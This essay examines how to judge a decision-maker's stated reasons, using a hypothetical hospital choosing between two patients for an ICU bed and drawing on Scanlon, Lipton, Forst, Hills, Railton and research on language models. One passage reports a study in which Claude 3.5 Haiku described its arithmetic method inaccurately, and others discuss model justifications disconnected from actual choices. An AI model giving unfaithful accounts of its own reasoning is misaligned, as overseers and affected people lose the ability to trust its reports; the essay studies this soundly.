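# Judging a Decision-Maker by Its Stated Reasons: Justification, Consistency and Tests of Moral Explanations

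## What a stated reason is, and four questions to ask of it

A stated reason is what a decision-maker offers in support of a choice, before or after making it. Judges write opinions, officials write letters explaining refusals, and language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a passage) can now produce a paragraph of reasons for almost any decision. Philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how much stated reasons should count in moral decisions. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing several things a person might want from a reason, and a worked example helps to distinguish them.

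In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a computer system to allocate intensive-care beds. Ana and Ben both need the only free bed. The system gives it to Ana, "because she is more likely to survive".

| | Age | Survival with the bed | Survival without it | Gain from the bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 35 | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Ben | 70 | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

The reason is most naturally read as comparing the two patients' chances of survival if given the bed, 80% against 60%, and on that reading it is true. Four questions remain. Is it a good reason for giving Ana the bed? Does it answer Ben, who will want to know why the system passed him over? Did it lead to the system's decision, given that the system also had both patients' ages on file? And will the system apply the same reason when the figures change? A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others.

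### Whether the reason is a good one

A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an option, whether or not anyone acted on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) takes the core of this definition from the philosopher T.M. Scanlon, and adds that such a reason can be outweighed. For example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass someone may be a stronger reason not to. So Ana's better chance can count in her favour without settling who should get the bed.

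The obvious alternative reason is how much the bed raises each patient's chance of survival. If Ana gets the bed, the expected number of survivors is 0.8 + 0.2, or 1.0. If Ben gets it, the expected number is 0.5 + 0.6, or 1.1. Over a hundred such pairs, always choosing the patient in Ben's position would save about ten more lives. For a hospital that wants to save the most lives, the stated reason is wrong because it counts survival that Ana would probably have had anyway as a benefit of the bed.

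Other aims besides saving the most lives are also defensible. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that both patients die is 16% when Ana gets the bed and 20% when Ben does, so someone who most wants to avoid losing both would choose Ana. Counting expected years of life also favors Ana. If survival would give her 45 more years and Ben 15, the bed adds 13.5 expected years for her and 6 for him. Whether a hospital may count years is disputed. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) discusses a similar case, a queue for donated kidneys, and lists age and expected survival among the things one may want to compare, alongside rules that would exclude race or religion whatever the consequences.

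A justification is an argument that a choice was right or permissible, and someone other than the decider may be able to give a better one. Choosing Ana may therefore be right even if the reason given for choosing her is poor.

### Whether it answers for Ben

Ben's family will ask why Ana got the bed rather than Ben. An answer to this kind of question is a contrastive explanation, and the philosopher of science Peter Lipton gave an influential account of it in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). He started from the view that explaining an event means giving its cause. But most causes explain nothing to the person asking. In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, Lipton imagines students who account for a late essay by mentioning the Big Bang.

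The contrast in a why-question limits which causes can answer it. Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why famine struck this year rather than in other years, while a failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Lipton requires the answer to cite a cause in the history of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative, which he calls the foil. In another example, Smith contracts paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he rather than Jones contracted paresis. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis, but it no longer explains the contrast.

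By this test, "because she needs intensive care" would fail as an answer to Ben, since he needs it too. "Because she is more likely to survive" at least names a difference between them. The philosopher David Lewis's rival account is easier to satisfy, because it requires only a cause of the actual outcome that would not have been a cause of the other one. Ana's need for care passes, since it helped her get the bed and would not have helped Ben get one. Lipton rejected Lewis's account because of cases like this. He argued that an invitation from Monash University does not explain why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford if Oxford had invited him too.

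But Ana and Ben differ in age as well as prognosis, so "because she is younger" would also name a difference. Lipton concedes that his account still has to settle what an explanation requires when there are several differences, some perhaps with opposing effects. His condition requires the difference to be a cause, but a reader can't tell from the wording of an answer which difference was the cause.

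Besides an explanation, Ben's family may want to hear why the choice was fair to him. To tell them, the hospital has to address his larger gain, 40 points against 30, which the system's answer leaves out. If the system gave that gain some weight, but not enough to change the choice, the answer should include that. If it gave the gain no weight, his family has a stronger complaint.

### Whether it moved the system

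A decider's operative reason is the consideration that actually moved it to act. Philosophers usually call this the motivating reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between normative and motivating reasons with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be her motivating reason. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Reducing obesity would still be a normative reason for the tax, but it would not be her motivating reason.

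A decision-maker can also have two reasons and act on only one. In the encyclopedia's example, a person vacuums early in the morning, knowing both that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The person could have acted on either reason. Similarly, age and survival both favoured Ana, so either could have been the reason for choosing her.

The term needs a looser sense for a machine, because we need not assume that the hospital's system has motives. Its operative reason is whatever consideration in its input actually produced the choice, even if that consideration is false. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she was unfaithful, although she wasn't. Likewise, if a clerk had mistyped Ana's chances, the figure in the file would explain the system's choice even though no fact about Ana supported it.

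Explaining a choice means saying what produced it, while justifying it means saying what makes it right. Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference with the case of John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it for him. His reason explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. They conclude that people subject to automated decisions need justifications but do not need explanations. Their model is the appeal court, which reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without asking what actually led her to her decision.

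In a footnote they make a significant concession by allowing an exception for evidence that the judge took a bribe. A bribe matters because it shows that the arguments in the opinion did not decide the case, and that the next case may go to whoever pays. It does not weaken the arguments themselves. Similarly, if the hospital had forbidden its system to count age and age decided anyway, a reviewer who examined only the argument about survival would never find out.

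Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the decision. Neither guarantees the other. For example, a program trained on human-written explanations to explain another program's output will tend to produce convincing text, but nothing in that training ties the text to how the other program works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because an implausible one would at least put the judge on guard.

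They conclude that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in testing whether it is faithful. Anyone who could judge that by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

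Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find a case where it misleads, and Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask whether it is faithful enough for a given task or range of cases. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, count an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate, even if it doesn't report every computation. By that standard, "more likely to survive" is not a faithful explanation if age also strongly influenced the decision. They also list soundness, meaning correct reasoning, among their criteria, but grant that it is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. They are right, since "because she is younger" could accurately report why a decision was made even if it is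 a bad reason.

Their paper includes an example of an inaccurate report. Researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, added 36 and 59. Internally, the model relied partly on something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method works, but the reply left out the lookup table.

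This kind of check required access to the model's internals, and even then the researchers had to interpret what they found. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, no one observes the decision process directly. Researchers rely on proxies, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

If the hospital's system is a language model, it generates its reasons as text, one fragment at a time, with each fragment depending on all the text before it. A model told to think step by step about the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5 and 12 cm will typically work out the third side (25 + 144 = 169, so 13 cm), add the three sides and then answer 30 cm. The text before the answer is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Recent models use special markers to separate the trace from the answer, as *Large Language Models Decide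 Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes. A justification can come after the answer. The prompt in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) asks for a series of steps, typically two to five, then a moral judgment, then a "final justification", for which it suggests an opening phrase. The model writes each part in the same way. The trace can influence the answer because it comes first, while the justification comes too late to do so. But coming first doesn't prove that the trace had any influence, because the model might have given the same answer anyway. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) raises the same worry about moral justifications, which can be fluent without having any causal connection to the model's choice.

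### Whether the system will keep to it

If Ana's chance of survival with the bed fell to 55% and everything else stayed the same, Ben's 60% would be the higher figure, and the reason the system gave for choosing Ana would favour Ben. Consistency with stated reasons means deciding other cases as those reasons imply, which here means giving Ben the bed.

Lipton helps explain why it is natural to use an altered case, a copy of the original with something changed. When people ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, he suggests, they often want to know only what would have been different about Smith had he stayed well. The ideal experiment would compare Smith with himself, and Jones is a stand-in. Nobody can run that experiment on Smith, but anyone with access to the hospital's system can run something close to it by entering Ana's file again with the new figure.

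Suppose that the system still picks Ana. Every measure that favoured her before now favours Ben. The bed adds only 5 percentage points to her chance of survival. On the earlier assumptions, that gives her 2.25 more expected years, compared with 6 for Ben. Giving her the bed also raises the chance that both patients die to 36%. A defender could reply that "more likely to survive" referred to her chances without the bed, which are still 50% to his 20%. That would be a strange reason to give her the bed, but the wording allows it. Nobody can tell whether a decision-maker has followed its stated reason unless that reason is specific enough to rule out some decisions.

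Suppose instead that the system switches to Ben. Its choices are then consistent with its stated reason, but that reason may not have produced them. A system that counted only expected years of life would also choose Ana in the original case and Ben in the altered one. Consistency also doesn't make a bad reason better. A hospital that always chose the patients most likely to survive if given a bed would keep passing over patients who would benefit more from one.

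### Four views of what the answer is worth

People can accept all of these distinctions and still disagree about how much the system's answer should count. One view is that a moral agent owes the people affected by its choice a justification, including why it rejected the alternative. Another is that conduct matters more, so the hospital should judge its system by whom it treats and how they fare, whatever reasons it prints. A third is that a stated reason commits the decider in later cases, so the system must choose Ben if Ana's chance drops to 55%. The most sceptical view is that deciders compose their reasons after the decision, so "because she is more likely to survive" is better evidence of what the hospital will accept than of how the system chose.

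## The view that a moral agent owes a justification, including for the option it rejected

Ben's family could accept losing the bed and still object to not being told why. If moral agents owe justifications to the people their choices affect, the family would be right to object. The hospital put something else ahead of Ben's interests, and he is a person who can ask what it was and whether it was important enough. The most developed argument for this view comes from contractualism, the moral theory Scanlon presented in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

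### Scanlon's test

According to the book's formula, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong if it breaks principles for general behaviour that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Applying this test requires deciding when a rejection is reasonable, and the hospital case illustrates how to do so.

The system's answer rests on the principle that the bed should go to whoever is more likely to survive with it. For Scanlon, the relevant objections to this principle are those that anyone in Ben's position would have, whatever their particular tastes and fears. He calls the grounds for these objections generic reasons. Under this principle, a patient in Ben's position loses a 40-point gain in the chance of survival. Under an alternative principle, which gives the bed to the patient whose chances it raises most, a patient in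 Ana's position loses a 30-point gain. If chances of survival are all that matter, Ben's objection to the first principle is stronger than Ana's objection to the second, so people in his position can reasonably reject the first.

This test requires considering the rejected option. A principle fails when the people it burdens have a stronger objection to it than anyone would have to some alternative. A heavy burden alone isn't enough, because every way of allocating one bed leaves somebody without it. A hospital that has considered only Ana's claim therefore doesn't yet know whether choosing her over Ben was permissible.

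Scanlon gives no formula for measuring burdens, and the result can depend on the measure. If burdens are measured in expected years of life, Ana would lose 13.5 under the alternative principle and Ben loses 6 under the original one, so her objection becomes the stronger. The test doesn't settle whether years should count, but it does show that the hospital has to justify to Ben's family its decision to count them.

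Scanlon anticipated the objection that this view is empty. As the review *What we owe to each other by T. M. Scanlon* explains, any plausible moral theory might aim to offer grounds that others could not reasonably reject. Utilitarians, who hold that an act is right only if it produces the greatest happiness, would presumably say their principle meets this standard.

Scanlon's theory differs from theirs because he lets people object only on their own behalf. In his best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. With enough viewers, a utilitarian who adds up their disappointment might have to leave Jones there until the match ends. Scanlon compares Jones's pain with what any single viewer would lose, and concludes that the station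 must free him at once.

The same restriction causes trouble when a rescuer can save either one person or two. Each of the three has the same objection to being left to die, so nothing seems to favour the larger group. Scanlon replied that the second person in that group could complain if her presence made no difference, since without her there would have been a tie. Michael Otsuka answered in 2000 that her complaint has force only when combined with the claim of the other person in her group, which means that Scanlon is adding claims together after all. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to guide hospitals, which often choose between groups of different sizes.

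Judith Jarvis Thomson raised a different objection in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). She argued that torturing babies for fun is wrong because of what it does to the babies, and that it seems odd to say it is wrong because people could reject a principle permitting it. A contractualist can agree that the cruelty is the reason to reject the principle, and add that the torturer has no comparable objection to a ban. Comparing objections adds nothing new in such a clear case, but it is more useful in the case of the hospital bed, where both patients have serious objections and the hospital has to say how they compare.

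### From having a justification to giving one

The hospital could pass Scanlon's test without telling Ben's family anything, because the test requires only that a justification exist, even if it didn't motivate the decider. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon argued that whether an act is permissible usually doesn't depend on the agent's reasons for it, although those reasons affect what the act means to other people. The Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks to help her husband's company may have introduced a permissible tax, but citizens would still have grounds to resent her. So contractualism on its own is compatible with Babic and colleagues' model of the appeal court, and doesn't establish that the hospital owes Ben's family an answer.

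In *The Right to Justification*, published in English in 2012, Rainer Forst holds that every person has a basic moral right to demand reasons for actions and institutions that affect them, and that those reasons must be reciprocal and general. To meet the first condition, people may not claim what they deny to others, or assume that others share their values and interests. To meet the second, they may not leave out the objections of anyone affected. A hospital that defended its choice by appealing to the glory of youthful achievement would fail the test of reciprocity, since Ben's family has no reason to share that ideal.

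Forst's right allows Ben's family to dispute the decision, rather than only have their interests weighed in it. This is useful in practice because they may know that the 20% figure predates a change in his treatment, or that the hospital has overlooked some burden. A decision-maker that works out privately what others could reasonably reject has to imagine their objections, and may get them wrong. But many of those affected can't take part. Ben himself may be unconscious, in which case someone else will have to speak for him.

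In *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), Angela Smith argues that people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgments about what counts as a reason, because it makes sense to ask them to defend those judgments. Philosophers call this responsibility as answerability. Smith discusses a person who forgets a close friend's birthday. The person didn't choose to forget, but the friend can fairly take the lapse as a sign of how much the friendship matters and ask for an account of it. Similarly, if a clerk put Ben's file aside because he thought that old patients could wait, he can be asked to justify it, even if he never consciously decided to do it. Asking him would be pointless if he had mislaid the file because he fainted.

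An excellent argument written by the hospital's lawyers would not satisfy Smith's demand, because it would leave out what the clerk thought. David Shoemaker objected in 2011 that Smith's account is too narrow, because some attitudes express what a person cares about even though the person can give no reasons for them. A parent's continuing love for a child who has done something terrible may be like that, and may need no defence. The objection has less force in the hospital case, because an allocation of beds has to be justified.

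### What it takes to understand a verdict

A person can answer a request for a justification by repeating one that somebody else wrote, but would then lack what Alison Hills calls moral understanding. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat and has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend and accepts the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but Eleanor does not understand why.

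Hills treats that understanding as a set of abilities. A person who has it can follow someone else's explanation of the verdict and give one in her own words. She can give the reason when told the verdict, and reach the verdict when told the reason. She can also do both in a similar case where some of the facts differ.

The last requirement distinguishes someone who understands a policy from someone who has memorised its answers. For example, two junior doctors work in a hospital that gives beds to the patients who gain most from them. Both say that Ben should have the bed because he would gain more than Ana. They then learn that his chance of survival without it is 45%, not 20%. The doctor who understands the policy sees that Ben's gain has shrunk to 15 points and that the bed should now go to Ana, while the doctor who memorised the answer still says Ben.

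Hills thinks these abilities matter partly because people who have them can act well reliably and justify themselves to others. Asking the decider for its reasons, and asking again with the facts changed, is therefore a way to find out whether it understands what it is doing, as well as a way to respect Ben. Good answers are stronger evidence of understanding than poor answers are of its absence, because some people act well without being able to say why.

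### The demand applied to machines

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, argued that people who could not understand an autonomous system's decisions would have no justified basis for trusting it, even if it behaved as well as is logically possible. They wanted systems whose outputs people could scrutinise and whose decisions could be justified when questioned.

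Baum and colleagues give the example of a care robot that serves three patients in separate rooms. The patients can call it for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation, but the robot doesn't learn how urgent a request is, so it has to work from probabilities. One patient needs resuscitating, and the robot has enough power to do it but not to get back to its charging station afterwards. If further emergencies are likely, a robot that maximises expected benefit may turn round and leave to recharge. Baum and colleagues think that at least some ethicists would call this wrong, and that people who saw it would stop trusting the robot in any case.

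Their remedy is to restrict the robot's choices with explicit moral principles, ranked by priority, and to use a formal theory of argument both to make the decision and to explain it. Such a robot could explain why it rejected an option by citing the principle that excluded it. A language model has no such list of principles to consult, and its explanation for rejecting an option may have no connection with how it chose.

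This matters for another argument for transparency, which appeals to duties to take proper account of a person's interests while making a decision. A decision-maker can breach these duties of consideration and still reach the right result. Suppose the hospital's system chose Ana without ever using Ben's figures, and Ana was the right choice. Ben was still entitled to have his claim weighed, and an argument written afterwards can't show that this happened. Babic and colleagues' case for doing without explanations is hard to maintain here, because the complaint is about the process and only a faithful explanation could answer it.

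It is less clear what it means for a program to consider someone. A system that reads Ben's figures and gives them almost no weight has used them, but hardly in the way his family would want. The duty falls more naturally on the hospital, which can fulfil it by finding out how much weight its system gives to patients' interests and refusing to use a system that gets this badly wrong.

Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues brought many of these concerns together in a roadmap for evaluating the moral competence of language models, published in *Nature* in February 2026. The roadmap distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told the UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham,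 "You can perform well but not understand." He and his co-authors argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, and they want to see such evidence before anyone relies on a model to allocate organ transplants.

Haas and colleagues call the main obstacle the facsimile problem. Later papers explain it differently, and the differences affect what a test would have to show. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) raises the concern that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) says that nothing in a model's architecture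 guarantees that the process behind a moral output resembles the reasoning the output appears to express.

A model that only reproduced familiar answers should do badly on an unfamiliar case. One without stable commitments might handle the unfamiliar case but reverse itself when the wording changed. A model could pass both tests, though, and still reach its verdicts in a way its stated argument doesn't describe, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match the method it used. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out, and *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* argues that current methods can't confirm that a verdict rests on morally important considerations. It proposes challenging the individual steps of a model's argument instead, on the theory that an imitation should fail under questioning. That seems optimistic,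 because models also learn from text full of objections and replies, and can imitate a good defence as well as a good argument. Researchers have since built several tests that grade justifications.

The roadmap's suggestions, as the UAB Reporter describes them, come close to Hills's idea of drawing the verdict in a changed case. Testers should write questions that models have not met before, such as the authors' puzzle about artificial insemination within a family. They should vary some facts that matter morally, such as whether a lie is part of planning a surprise party, and others that don't, such as whether someone tells it on a Monday or a Tuesday. They should also repeat each scenario in different words and formats, since researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or called for a brief open reply. The authors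 don't think a clever test can deal with moral disagreement between cultures, and suggest that evaluating competence may need an international effort.

May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, but his argument doesn't quite establish that they lack it. He also says that nobody yet has tests for it, and a lack of tests is a reason to suspend judgment. Some of the evidence is more favourable to the models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that leading models, asked to list what a good moral analysis of a case should cover, included 83–89% of the considerations on lists written by people. The models' lists also contained at least 2.26 times as many unique considerations. The paper presents this as evidence that models can identify morally relevant facts and recognise their significance, and it treats weighing those facts against one another as a further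 ability. Ben's family would need a system with both abilities, because one with only the first might mention his 40-point gain in every explanation and never let it affect a decision.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* records a more basic doubt about whether "moral competence" is a suitable term for language models at all. Smith's account suggests one way to take this doubt seriously while still demanding reasons. If a system makes no judgments of its own, the people who built it and chose to use it have to answer for what it does.

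### When the rejected option was no worse

The discussion so far has assumed that the hospital could tell Ben's family why choosing him would have been worse, but sometimes it would not have been worse. A committee of doctors might weigh Ben's larger gain against Ana's additional years and, after careful thought, be unable to say that either choice is better. Even then, the two choices may not be equally good. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one should make it the better choice. Yet if Ana's chance of survival with the bed rose from 80% to 81%, the committee might reasonably remain undecided.

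Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and they disagree about what it shows. The committee may simply not know which choice is better. John Broome argues that "better than" is vague, so some cases have no definite answer. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such options can still be compared. She proposed a fourth relation, "on a par", in addition to better, worse and equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, running from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that no single small improvement could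 make a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Critics point out that this form of argument is risky, since the same reasoning would prove that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains one removes.

If Chang or Raz is right about the bed, then "we rejected Ben because that option was worse" is false, but a decision-maker under pressure to explain every rejection will be tempted to say it anyway. Chang suggests that people facing options on a par can create a reason for one of them by committing to it. That idea is attractive for choosing a career, but it would be a poor answer to Ben, because his claim doesn't get any weaker when the staff commit to Ana.

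Scanlon's test offers a better one. It compares a principle that lets staff choose as they please between such patients with one that makes them toss a coin. Patients who lose out to a doctor's preference have a real objection to the first, and tossing a coin takes almost no effort. If the hospital tossed a coin, it could tell Ben's family that Ana won the toss. That explanation would even pass Lipton's test for a contrastive explanation, without implying that Ben's claim was weaker.

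Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that moral conflicts are often more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. When people find that two of their beliefs conflict, they normally give one up and it no longer troubles them, but a desire can persist after it loses to another. Williams's example is Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Even if Agamemnon believes that he acted for the best, he may lie awake afterwards, and Williams denied that this would show confusion. Philosophers call what remains after such a choice a moral remainder.

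Williams also explained how this could be consistent. Suppose an agent ought to do each of two things but can't do both. If it follows that the agent ought to do both together, and if "ought" implies "can", there is a contradiction. Williams avoided it by rejecting the step from two separate obligations to a single obligation to do both, whereas many philosophers would say that only one of the obligations was real. Opponents can reply that regret proves little, since a person may grieve over a loss without having left any duty unfulfilled. Even so, someone who breaks a promise in order to help at an accident usually owes the other person an explanation, and perhaps some effort to make up for it, because the promise still matters after the accident has outweighed it.

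Parity and remainders are reasons not to demand proof that the rejected option was worse, or that its claims came to nothing, but we can still demand that the decider say what it gave up and why that was permissible. The hospital could tell Ben's family that the bed would have raised his chances by more than it raised Ana's, that it chose her because of the years she stood to gain, and that it doesn't think her survival cancels his loss. His family would then know how the hospital had decided, and could dispute the weight it gave to years.

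This weaker demand is easier to abuse, because a careless decision-maker could call every difficult choice a matter of parity and say that either option was permissible. A possible check comes from the small-improvement argument. Options on a par may remain so when one improves slightly, but a large enough improvement should settle the choice. If a hospital gives Ana the bed but can't say how much worse her prospects would have to be for Ben to get it instead, it has given his family little reason to think that it weighed the two claims.

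## The view that a decider should be judged by what it does

A hospital that explains its decisions badly may still allocate beds well. Another reason to judge deciders by their conduct is that some people who act well can't sensibly explain why, while others can defend at length the terrible things they do.

### Huckleberry Finn

The best-known example of someone who acts better than he reasons comes from Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy from Missouri, is rafting down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience troubles him because he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never done him any harm. He sets off for the shore to report Jim. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick but keeps going. Then two men hunting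 runaway slaves ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't. He says the man is white, and afterwards he blames his own weakness.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that Huck has arguments for turning Jim in and none for protecting him. Huck protects Jim only out of sympathy, which Bennett treats as a feeling and not a judgment about what to do. Huck did the right thing, even though anyone grading his explanation would have to fail him and he plainly lacks what Hills calls moral understanding.

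Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler had principles and could state them. When his doctor protested against the plan to murder the Jews, Himmler acknowledged the suffering it would cause and described it as a burden he had to bear. Bennett thinks Himmler was sincere and felt some of the same sympathy that stopped Huck, but Himmler followed his principles anyway.

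Bennett still thinks people should have principles. Huck decides to give up on morality and do whatever comes handiest, and Bennett expects this to turn out well only because Huck's sympathies are broad and kind. Most people have periods of anger or meanness when their sympathies fail, and principles can help them act well then. But people should also revise a principle when they can't bear what it leads to.

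Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, gives Huck more credit. On her reading, his time with Jim has shown him that Jim is a person like himself, although he never puts this into words. He even apologises to Jim, which would be unthinkable if he really saw him as property. When he can't turn Jim in, he is largely responding to the fact that Jim is a person, which is what makes helping him right. So Huck has a good operative reason that he can't state. Arpaly holds that people deserve praise for doing the right thing if they do it for the reasons that make it right, whether or not they know that those are moral reasons. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, disagrees, arguing that an action has moral worth only if the person doing it knows that it is right.

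For someone deciding whether to rely on Huck, the more useful question is what he would do next. If he acted only from pity, he might abandon a runaway he had not had time to befriend. If he has begun to see through the views he grew up with, he is more reliable. Neither asking him nor seeing one rescue will settle which is true. Arpaly imagines the Nazi minister Joseph Goebbels, tired after a long day, giving in to compassion and letting a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. She doesn't think he would deserve praise for it, and nobody should rely on him to do it again.

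### What makes an act right, and how to decide

Consequentialists, who judge acts by how much good they do, have a more general reason for separating right action from stated reasons. Railton (1984) distinguished two forms of consequentialism. Under subjective consequentialism, people should work out which available act would do the most good and then try to do it. Objective consequentialism is only a criterion of rightness, under which the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, and it leaves open how people should decide what to do.

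Someone who accepts the criterion may have good reason not to think about it while deciding. In an emergency, people can die while someone stops to calculate, so a person who cares about results should learn to respond quickly. That habit will sometimes lead to mistakes that a moment's thought would have prevented, but it is worth having if the person would make more mistakes in emergencies without it. Railton also imagines a demon who punishes humanity whenever people fail to reason as Kant recommended. Consequentialists in that world would have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase their own theory from human memory. People would then sincerely give Kantian reasons for acts that were right because of their consequences.

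His more realistic example is Juan, whose wife Linda lives in another city. One week she seems depressed, and he makes an extra trip to see her. Suppose he knows that the fare would do more good if he sent it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. An objective consequentialist will say the trip was wrong. But if Juan were the kind of man who could have stayed home, he would have been less devoted to Linda, and might have become more cynical and done less good over his lifetime. So Juan may act wrongly because of his character, even if it is the best character he could have.

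If Railton is right, an honest account of how someone decided can leave out everything that makes the act right or wrong. Juan's "I love Linda" is true but doesn't mention the well. A reviewer has to look at an act's effects to judge whether it did the most good, and at many of Juan's acts to judge whether he has a good way of deciding.

But Railton still expects Juan to give some reasons. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan replies that the world is better for having close relationships in it, and that people who try to save it single-handed tend to burn out. If he thought his way of life indefensible, he would want to change it. He has to justify his way of deciding, but not each decision separately. A hospital could likewise argue that it needn't justify each bed allocation made by a system that gives no reasons, provided it can defend using the system.

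The hospital might not have to publicly defend what it does. Some philosophers think a moral theory can be true only if people could always announce it openly without violating it. Railton rejects this condition because announcing a theory, like any other act, might have bad effects. Forst could hardly agree, since the right to justification, as he describes it, belongs to the people affected, and they can't dispute a defence that the hospital keeps to itself.

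### The case for accuracy in machines

London observes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that doctors routinely overestimate how well they diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods that often do better. In 2019 he argued that hospitals choosing such systems should value accuracy more than explanation, partly because medicine has always depended on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still not sure why lithium stabilises mood.

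Treatments backed by convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying at higher rates.

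London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". In reply, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) suggest in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. That matters even to someone who cares only about results, because an accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly defends explanations that only approximate how a system works, arguing that they can make doctors and systems more accurate together. Both arguments treat explanations as a means to better conduct, so they fail if a trial shows that the explanations don't help.

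Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues against requiring all AI systems to be able to explain their decisions. He would expect his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. He thinks the need for an explanation depends on whether the decision can harm someone, not on who or what makes it. A bank's program that flags card payments as suspicious only needs to do this well, because the customer can confirm a flagged payment.

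Robbins says the same of a program that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. According to the 2018 press report he cites, it was right 93% of the time, against 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. His claim that it can't cause harm, since a case it misses would have been missed without it, is too strong. He concedes in a footnote that operators might come to assume that nothing is wrong unless the program alerts them, and then miss cases they would once have caught.

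However, Robbins doesn't support the hospital's system. He thinks an opaque program shouldn't make decisions that require an explanation, such as refusing someone a loan. He also doesn't think it would help to make the program explain its decisions. To check its explanations, people would already have to know which considerations are acceptable, and then they could write those considerations into an ordinary program. This last step doesn't follow, because a hospital may know that blood pressure is an acceptable consideration and race is not, without knowing how to combine two hundred medical measurements into an estimate of survival.

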